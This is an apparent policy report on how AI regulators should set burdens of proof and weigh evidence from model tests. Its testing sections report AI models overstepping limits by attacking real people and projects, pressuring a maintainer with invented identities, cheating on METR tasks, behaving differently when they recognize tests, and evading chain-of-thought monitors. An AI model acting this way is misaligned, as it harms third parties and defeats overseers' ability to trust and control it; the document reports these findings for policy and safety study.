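The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is the closest match to the position of an AI agency that can only react. It left about 62,000 chemicals on the market, and the EPA had to prove that one presented an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency spent ten years on a ban on asbestos, and a federal appeals court threw out most of it in 1991. The Government Accountability Office found that in about three decades the EPA had used this power to restrict only five of those chemicals or groups of chemicals. A company could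 start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the agency, unless the agency acted. In 2016 Congress kept the words "unreasonable risk" but required the EPA to make a decision on every new chemical and to restrict any it has too little information to judge. The test had always been workable in principle, since laboratories can measure toxicity and exposure, but the EPA could not prove a risk when nobody had made those measurements.

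### What would trigger action under the AI proposals

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the US House text defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A risk can be present long before the harm occurs. The Supreme Court read a similar phrase in hazardous waste law this way in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), where it said that the threat had to exist now but its effects could come later. On this reading, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that gives real help with biological weapons even if any attack is a year away. A developer would reply that "imminent" must add something to "foreseeable and material", the words that already define a catastrophic risk. Congress should say which reading it wants. The broader one makes more sense for weapons, because suspending a model does little good once an attacker has the instructions.

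The bill also does not define "adequate evidence", the standard the Secretary must meet at the company's hearing. Federal contracting rules require adequate evidence to suspend a contractor temporarily, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. To bar a contractor for years, the government normally needs a preponderance of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act sets no standard of evidence for renewing an order, though renewals could keep a model off the market indefinitely. At the hearing, the Secretary must give the company all the information behind the order, with no exception for classified material, so a Secretary with secret intelligence would have to share it or argue the case without it.

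Anthropic's draft sets a higher bar by requiring a foreseeable and imminent risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that a judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This one-sided instruction looks like the draft's worst flaw.

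The draft is also more cautious than the company was in June. Dario Amodei then wanted a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's framework from that month listed four catastrophic risks, including AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026). The October trigger omits that risk, though the draft deals with it elsewhere. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to rewrite the clause on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Hashim adds only that the company suggested it would address some of the other complaints in future proposals.

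Maria Cantwell's framework includes audits before release. The developer would have to show that it meets NIST's standards, and nobody would have to prove that its model was dangerous. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* approves of the choice of NIST because its standards are usually voluntary and flexible. The standards would lose much of that flexibility if developers had to meet them before selling anything.

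In September, Senate negotiators were considering another approach, combining a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care normally requires a company to take reasonable precautions, so a careful developer could meet it and still produce a dangerous model.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is the strictest recent bill and would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system run by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would have developers demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*,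 2026).

| Proposal | Trigger or test | Who bears the burden | Likely result if evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Model stays available, perhaps after a short suspension |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk from a short list of causes | Commerce Department | Model stays available |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has already happened | Homeland Security Department | Model stays available |
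| Cantwell's framework | Audit against federal safeguards | Developer | Release waits |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval | Developer | Release waits |
| Jayapal's framework | Demonstrated safety and federal approval | Developer | Release waits |

### When the evidence is thin

The burden of proof matters most when nobody has run a proper test. Without that evidence, the model goes on sale if the agency must prove it dangerous, but stays in the laboratory if the developer must prove it safe.

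Once there is some evidence, the standard of proof matters more than who bears the burden. Suppose a developer's model has had mixed results on several tests, and officials conclude that there is a 10 percent chance it could give real help with a biological weapon. If the standard were "more likely than not," the model would be allowed whether the agency had to prove danger or the developer had to prove safety. But if Congress required developers to show "reasonable assurance" of safety, and officials took that to mean 99 percent, they would block every model with more than a 1 percent chance of danger. A law that required the agency to show that danger was more likely than not would block only models with more than a 50 percent chance. Many frontier models may well fall between those two figures.

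Congress could leave the burden of proving that a model is dangerous on the agency, but have the agency presume danger if the developer skips a required test or hides the result. This would give companies a reason to run tests that might reveal problems.

Putting the burden on developers works badly if the government hasn't said what they must prove. In June, Dean Ball, who contributed to Trump's AI strategy as a White House official, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the officials themselves, knew what would satisfy the administration's informal reviews. He predicted that officials would therefore answer "no" whenever a company asked to release a model. They have since allowed releases, so his prediction was too strong, but companies still had little idea what approval required.

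*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a remedy from export law. For decades, the government published the encryption strength that required a review but kept its assessment methods secret. An AI agency could similarly publish the level of hacking ability that counts as dangerous without publishing the test.

A clear standard is hard to write while the science is young. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan for a federal law, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would start with voluntary reviews and, TechCentral reports, make passing a test compulsory only after the method had proved "effective and robust". His plan needs a deadline, though,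 because the companies would fund the body that develops the test and would have little reason to hurry.

### What a wrong decision costs

An agency can mistakenly block a safe model or allow the release of a dangerous one, and a test that makes one mistake less likely usually makes the other more likely. The agency can compare the two mistakes with a simple calculation.

Suppose a month's delay costs $0.4 billion, half of it the Example developer's lost revenue and half the value that its customers would have gained. Blocking the model for that month pays if the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm is greater than the cost of delay. The chance therefore has to exceed the cost of delay divided by the size of the harm:

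- for a $1 billion harm, 0.4 ÷ 1 = 40 percent;
- for a $100 billion harm, 0.4 ÷ 100 = 0.4 percent.

The same calculation can include deaths if officials assign them a dollar value, as they do for road safety. At the Transportation Department's figure of about $14 million per life, 50 deaths count as $0.7 billion and justify a month's delay only if the chance of harm is above 57 percent. For 10,000 deaths, or $140 billion, a 0.3 percent chance is enough. A rule requiring proof that harm is more likely than not would therefore work tolerably well for the smallest disasters the bills cover but very badly for the largest.

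The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this reasoning in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Makers of lead additives for gasoline argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm before restricting the additives under a law covering products that "will endanger" public health. The court disagreed, and held that a small chance of a great harm can count as danger just as a large chance of a small harm can. Congress could write the same test into an AI law by telling the agency to weigh likelihood and severity together.

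This calculation leaves out what the agency might learn during the month. Suppose the chance of a $100 billion disaster is 0.2 percent a month. That is below the break-even point of 0.4 percent, so a month's delay alone isn't worthwhile. But over a year of use the chance adds up to about 2.4 percent, an expected loss of $2.4 billion. If a month of testing would catch and fix half of such dangers, it would save an expected $1.2 billion at a cost of $0.4 billion. A short delay for testing can therefore be worthwhile even when a delay without testing isn't.

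Other omissions make blocking look better than it is. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, an order against the Example developer might prevent only a quarter of the harm, which would raise the required chance from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. A delayed model might also have helped hospitals find the flaws in their own networks. Two further simplifications make blocking look worse than it is. Some of the company's lost revenue would go to competitors, so it wouldn't be a loss to the country. The calculation also treats a disaster that society can't recover from as only a larger loss, though most people would pay extra to avoid one.

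The weakest part of this calculation is the probability estimate. Experts might sincerely put the same danger at 4 percent, 0.4 percent or 0.04 percent, and the result depends on which estimate is right. The calculation is more useful to Congress for deciding how strict the law should be than to a judge deciding a case.

### What strict and lax tests have cost

In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that American patients were dying because the FDA approved drugs years after European regulators did. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The delay protected Americans from practolol, though it also kept them from getting useful drugs of the same type.

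The reactor designer NuScale says it spent over $500 million and two million labor hours on its application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It applied at the end of 2016, and the commission finished certifying the design in January 2023. Later that year, NuScale and its first customers cancelled their project after its expected price rose sharply. Licensing was only one of the causes, but a long review is especially hard on a company with no other product.

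Lax safety tests have led to deaths, sometimes even under strict written rules. Boeing's 737 MAX had to meet a numerical standard for catastrophic failures, but Boeing let new flight control software rely on a single sensor and wrongly assumed that pilots would respond quickly if the software misfired. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Placing the burden of proof on the regulator can also lead to deaths. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a stricter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not first shown that the old limit left a significant risk. The agency gathered more evidence and imposed the same limit in 1987. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989) estimated that exposures above the stricter limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukemia. The wide range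 shows how uncertain the risk remained even after scientists had studied benzene for decades.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI models, partly because he thought it lacked a sound analysis of where the technology was heading. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report helped shape the disclosure law that California passed in 2025.

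Several of those experts were among the 20 researchers who wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Their recommendations include encouraging companies to test models before release, making companies more open about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

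In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that demands for strong evidence can delay necessary rules, as when tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to hold off regulation. Evidence about AI is also lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and because familiar harms are easier to measure than new ones. The paper sets out 15 goals for improving the evidence, and argues that governments shouldn't need proof of harm before adopting rules that produce it.

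The papers agree more than their titles imply, since both call for laws that make companies reveal more. They leave largely open the harder question of how much evidence should justify stopping a model. The tobacco comparison doesn't answer it, because doctors had strong statistics linking cigarettes to cancer by the mid-1960s and nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes. The comparison is more useful as a warning about who controls the evidence. In AI, as in tobacco, the companies that would lose from a finding of danger hold much of the data.

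Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argues that companies should adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they do their products. He accepts that the early versions will lack rigorous justification, and asks critics to look at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. This is sensible for voluntary commitments, but an agency has less freedom because a court can set aside a poorly justified rule. Congress could address this by directing the agency to issue interim thresholds within, say, a year, despite incomplete evidence, and to reconsider them annually.

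How long officials wait before setting a rule should depend on the harm. The Hugging Face breach gave them real evidence about agents that escape their tests, and nobody died. They can learn from many such incidents before deciding on a rule. The first incident involving biological weapons may not be harmless, so officials should accept indirect evidence there, such as a model's performance on laboratory questions, despite its limits.

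### How closely a court should check

Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could overturn a final agency order only if it was "arbitrary" or otherwise unlawful. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court used this standard to set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, because officials hadn't explained why they didn't simply require airbags. But in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, a case decided the same month about how much radiation might leak from buried nuclear waste, the Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Predictions about frontier AI models seem to fit that description easily, and *Loper Bright* mainly changed who decides what a statute means, not who judges technical facts.

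Under the FRONTIER Act, courts would defer to the AI agency, so it would win most cases if it kept a decent record. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide everything afresh. Deference protects a careful agency from a judge who doesn't understand the tests, but it also protects a president's appointee who uses a technical excuse to punish a company.

Congress could have judges decide, without deferring to the agency, whether a test happened as the agency described, whether the developer had a chance to repeat it, and whether rival models got the same result. Judges can answer these questions, with help from a neutral expert, and would defer to the agency only on its forecast of what the tested ability might lead to. The questions would have been difficult for the government in June 2026 if Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same software flaws.

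### A test for the Example developer

For the Example developer, these choices might produce a test that is harder for the agency to meet the longer its orders last, and that shifts the burden of proof to the company only after a clear warning.

| Decision | What someone must show | Burden and standard | Court's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold of up to seven days | A catastrophic risk that a pause could prevent | Agency, reasonable grounds | Claims of retaliation only |
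| Longer suspension | The model adds materially to the risk from models already on sale, after weighing likelihood and severity | Agency, more likely than not | Judge decides facts and defers on forecasts |
| Release after a model crosses a published danger threshold | Safeguards bring the risk down to a published level | Developer, reasonable assurance | Judge must approve any block that lasts beyond the waiting period |

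The third row carries a constitutional risk. *Freedman v. Maryland* puts the burden of proof on the censor, so a developer whose model counted as speech could object to having to prove the model safe. The agency would have a better defense if the burden shifted to the developer only after the agency had proved to a judge that the model crossed the threshold.

In the case with the 10 percent chance, the agency could pause the release for a week based on the mixed results and repeat the tests. If the model stayed below the threshold, it would go on sale, and the agency could stop it later only with better evidence. If it crossed the threshold, nobody would need to argue about whether the chance was 10 percent or 2 percent, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards work.

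## What tests of AI models can and cannot prove

An official deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, or whether its safeguards work, would rely mostly on five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How testers get it | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Give the model hard tasks, such as taking over a simulated network | The model can do at least this much | What it could do with better tools or a bigger budget |
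| Safeguard test | Have experts try to get past the model's protections | How much effort a bypass took them | Whether someone else would find a quicker one |
| Conduct test | Put the model where it could break its instructions | How often it did so there | What it does elsewhere, or when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Human trial | Assign people at random to work with or without the model | How much it helped them | How much a newer model would help, or help other people |
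| Incident record | Collect reports of what went wrong in use | That a failure can happen | How often it happens, unless someone counts the uses |

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has kept publishing its findings while CAISI has stopped.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the Example developer runs its new model 1,000 times in a test of conduct and sees no misbehavior. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because 1,000 runs can easily miss a rare failure. If the model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make the clean record less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

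For 1,000 runs without a failure, this upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. At that rate, if customers ran the model 10 million times a day, it would fail 30,000 times. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

Three million runs are affordable for short questions but not for long tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI hacking test in which the newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, that many runs would cost about $504 million, more than the Example developer spent on training. They would take over five years with 1,000 running at once.

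The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. Testers usually write a limited number of scenarios and run each several times. If 500 clean runs consist of 100 scenarios run five times each, the bound is 0.6 percent if the repeats are independent. But if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3 percent. Testers can't tell from a clean record which figure is closer, because they have no failures to compare.

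Agents can also influence one another. AISI's *Incident Report* on a hacking evaluation in July 2026 describes an agent that left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

Running a test more times doesn't make it more realistic. The bound on the failure rate applies only to the situations in the test, and customers will use the model in others. A criminal will search for the one prompt in a million that works, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to his chances of success. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

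### Tests of dangerous capabilities

One success in a capability test shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw out its full ability, a problem called *under-elicitation*.

AISI tests hacking ability with 95 narrow tasks and with simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks, against 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An official should treat those scores as a tie. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent. Those two successes are still enough to conclude that the model can carry out the whole attack in a simulation.

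AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI considers the results a minimum, since a bigger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it might have raised the scores.

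Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The network had no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models more initial access than it intended. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". An official could conclude that both models can take over a well-defended small network once they are partly inside it. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

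Under-elicitation matters most when a developer claims that its model falls below a threshold. AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computation. The agency should therefore ask how much computation the testers used and reject a low score from a test that used little.

A developer's own tests deserve more trust when the result hurts the company. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken out of a web browser's protections and taken control of a hardened operating system, and rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity. The company had commercial reasons to rate the model lower, so an official could accept the rating without repeating the work.

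### Three scores for one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its test result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

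| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of competing models, mainly because of other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

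If a regulation set a danger threshold at 40 hours, the same runs could put GPT-5.6 Sol on either side of it, depending on how cheating is scored. The agency would have to choose the scoring rule before the test, or the company and the officials would each argue for the rule that suited them. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work, but less sense for measuring danger, because a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test has shown a skill that matters for hacking. Officials could still conclude that this model cheats, and should record that as a finding about its conduct.

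### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Models now beat experts on some written tests of biology, but a high score doesn't show that a beginner could use the model to make something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this question with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual biological safeguards.

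Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

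So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This trial had about a quarter as many people in each group.

An official could conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most beginners to do this work within eight weeks. The trial doesn't show that the models gave no help, and it doesn't show how much they would help a trained biologist. It is also weak evidence about a model released in 2027. Developers had already released newer models by the time the results appeared, about six months after the trial ended.

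Trials like this are too slow to run before every release, so they would be more useful as a check on the cheaper tests. If scores on written biology tests rise sharply and a new trial still finds little benefit, the agency should give those scores less weight. For now the evidence conflicts. In December 2025, AISI said that AI was already helping people without expertise succeed at laboratory work they could not do before.

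### Tests of safeguards

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time they needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

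Safeguards can improve a great deal without becoming impossible to bypass. An official could certify that a skilled team with a stated level of access found no universal jailbreak in a stated number of hours. That certification would not account for attackers sharing their methods. If one person spends 20 hours finding a bypass and posts it online, everyone else can use it within minutes. The agency would therefore also need to know how fast the developer notices and blocks a bypass.

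### Tests of how a model behaves

AISI found its most direct evidence of misconduct by accident. In its July 2026 evaluation, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' filters and left internet access on so the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations outside the challenge. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

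Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent. That rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because in some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a way that misled the agent into treating the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions, so the error doesn't fully explain the behavior. An official could conclude that the behavior is possible and serious enough to require containment, without knowing how common it is.

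AISI built a simulation of 100 hacking challenges in which another AI model played the part of the internet, so no real person was at risk. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

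The failure rate depends heavily on the instructions. In the 10 scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49, or about 8 percent. A certificate that gave a failure rate without the instructions would therefore mean very little. The agency could also learn that a small change in wording prevents most of the attacks, but that some remain even after a clear prohibition.

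OpenAI reached a more favorable conclusion, that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This and AISI's finding could both be true, because AISI tested only difficult hacking challenges with the filters off. An official should ask which situation is closer to the intended use rather than average the two findings.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for these tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July incident in a simulation and gave Mythos 5 increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. Yet when allowed to continue the task, it attacked in every observed run. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it still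 did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also behave worse, if it treats the test as a simulation with no real consequences. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied the first problem with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to reason through written rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In the tests, one model, o3, took covert actions 13 percent of the time before the training and 0.4 percent after it. But the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. An official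 could conclude that the training helped, but not that it would reduce covert actions as much in real use.

Models have become better at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Shown one of each, a model would pick out the test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. In every company's series of models, the newest did best. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 20 percent of cases at the start of its training and 80 percent by the end. The model may have recognized tests more often than that, because it can do so without writing it down.

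In AISI's second round of simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Anthropic's newer models did so far less often, in 1 percent of runs for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But they also raised the possibility of a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had made its models better behaved or better at spotting tests.

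GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite doubt. In 89 percent of runs, it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even then, since some models claim to be in a simulation when they aren't. Mythos 5, for example, had referred to the real people it targeted in July as "personas". A regulator should follow this recommendation and give much less weight to good behavior in a test that the model recognized.

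*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. An agency needs a rule for such cases. It could disregard the test, leaving the developer to supply better evidence.

### Reading a model's reasoning

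Most of these findings depend on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Developers also use software that reads this text to catch misconduct, but this monitoring may be getting less effective. OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade its monitors, though mostly in tests where they were told to try. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought.

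A model's written reasoning can mislead even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with false claims that its target was simulated, and every clearly invalid argument that the AISI researchers found supported that conclusion. A monitor looking for harmful intentions might have found no problem in those claims. Anthropic thinks its own monitor would probably have missed the model's behavior in a separate incident for this reason. The agency should therefore require developers to keep complete records of what their agents did, and treat the written reasoning as useful but weaker evidence.

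METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaves much less, METR may become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't determine whether a model has done this, and that finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

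### How testers can get better evidence

Repeated testing helps overcome the problem of small samples, but it also lets developers pick the best result. A model that fails in 0.3 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If the company repeats the whole test 20 times, the chance that at least one test shows no failures rises to 64 percent. The agency should require developers to register each test before they run it and report every result.

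Testing can continue after release, when there are many more runs to check. If the developer in the example checked a random 1 percent of 10 million daily runs and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 100,000, or 300 failures a day across all runs. If its monitor caught only half of the failures in the runs it checked, the bound would double to 600 a day. Both figures are far below 30,000, but the developer can get them only after exposing the public to the model. A limited release would reduce that exposure.

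Testing a model without its safeguards shows what a criminal with stolen weights or a working jailbreak could do with it. If the model can't do the dangerous task even then, the quality of the safeguards matters much less. The official still needs to test the version customers will get, because it may behave quite differently. Removing safeguards also makes testing more dangerous, as AISI learned in July. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

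Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might eventually reveal whether a model thinks it is being tested without relying on what it writes. Heidari and colleagues studied six openly available models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that could separate test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which answers showed awareness. Artificially strengthening the pattern in four of the models generally made them mention tests more often, so it seems to affect what they write. An official could use such a signal as a reason to doubt a clean result, but it isn't reliable enough to show that a model was unaware of being tested.

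Independent replication would catch mistakes that AISI's own staff could easily overlook, such as its misconfigured router. A replication adds little evidence unless it differs from the original. AISI's two rounds of simulations gave similar rates for GPT-6 Astra, 29 and 32 percent, but both came from the same institute and used the same method. Suppose again that a model has no failures on 100 scenarios and tends to respond the same way when a scenario is rerun. Another 500 runs of those scenarios would leave the upper bound on its failure rate at 3 percent, while a second team that wrote 100 different scenarios and also found no failures would cut it to 1.5 percent.

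## Choosing who tests the models and who pays them

Somebody has to pick that second team, pay it and get it access to the developer's systems. There are four ways to do this, and each is already in use somewhere.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the tester | Main advantage | Main danger | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests itself | Developer | Its staff know the model best | Managers can lean on staff or bury a result | Aircraft certification, most AI testing today |
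| Developer hires an evaluator | Developer | An outsider looks, at no cost to taxpayers | The evaluator wants the contract renewed | Company accounts, FRONTIER Act |
| Government assigns the evaluator | Agency picks, companies pay into a fund | Bad news doesn't cost the evaluator work | The agency may play favorites | Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat |
| Government tests | Agency, from taxes or fees | Testers can use classified information | Too few staff, political pressure | The UK's AISI |

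Developers will keep testing their own models under any law, because they need to know what they have built. Congress therefore has to decide who checks their work.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They picked 233 by lottery for the new system and left the other 240 under the old rules. For the 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. They also sent engineers to repeat a sample of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

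Auditors under the old rules reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particles in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new scheme, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

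This is unusually good evidence, but it has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also much easier to check than a model. An engineer can return to the same chimney and get a comparable number, whereas METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. Random assignment can remove an evaluator's reason to please the developer, but a regulator would still need an agreed way to measure danger.

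### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing largely chose these people. They acted for the government, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

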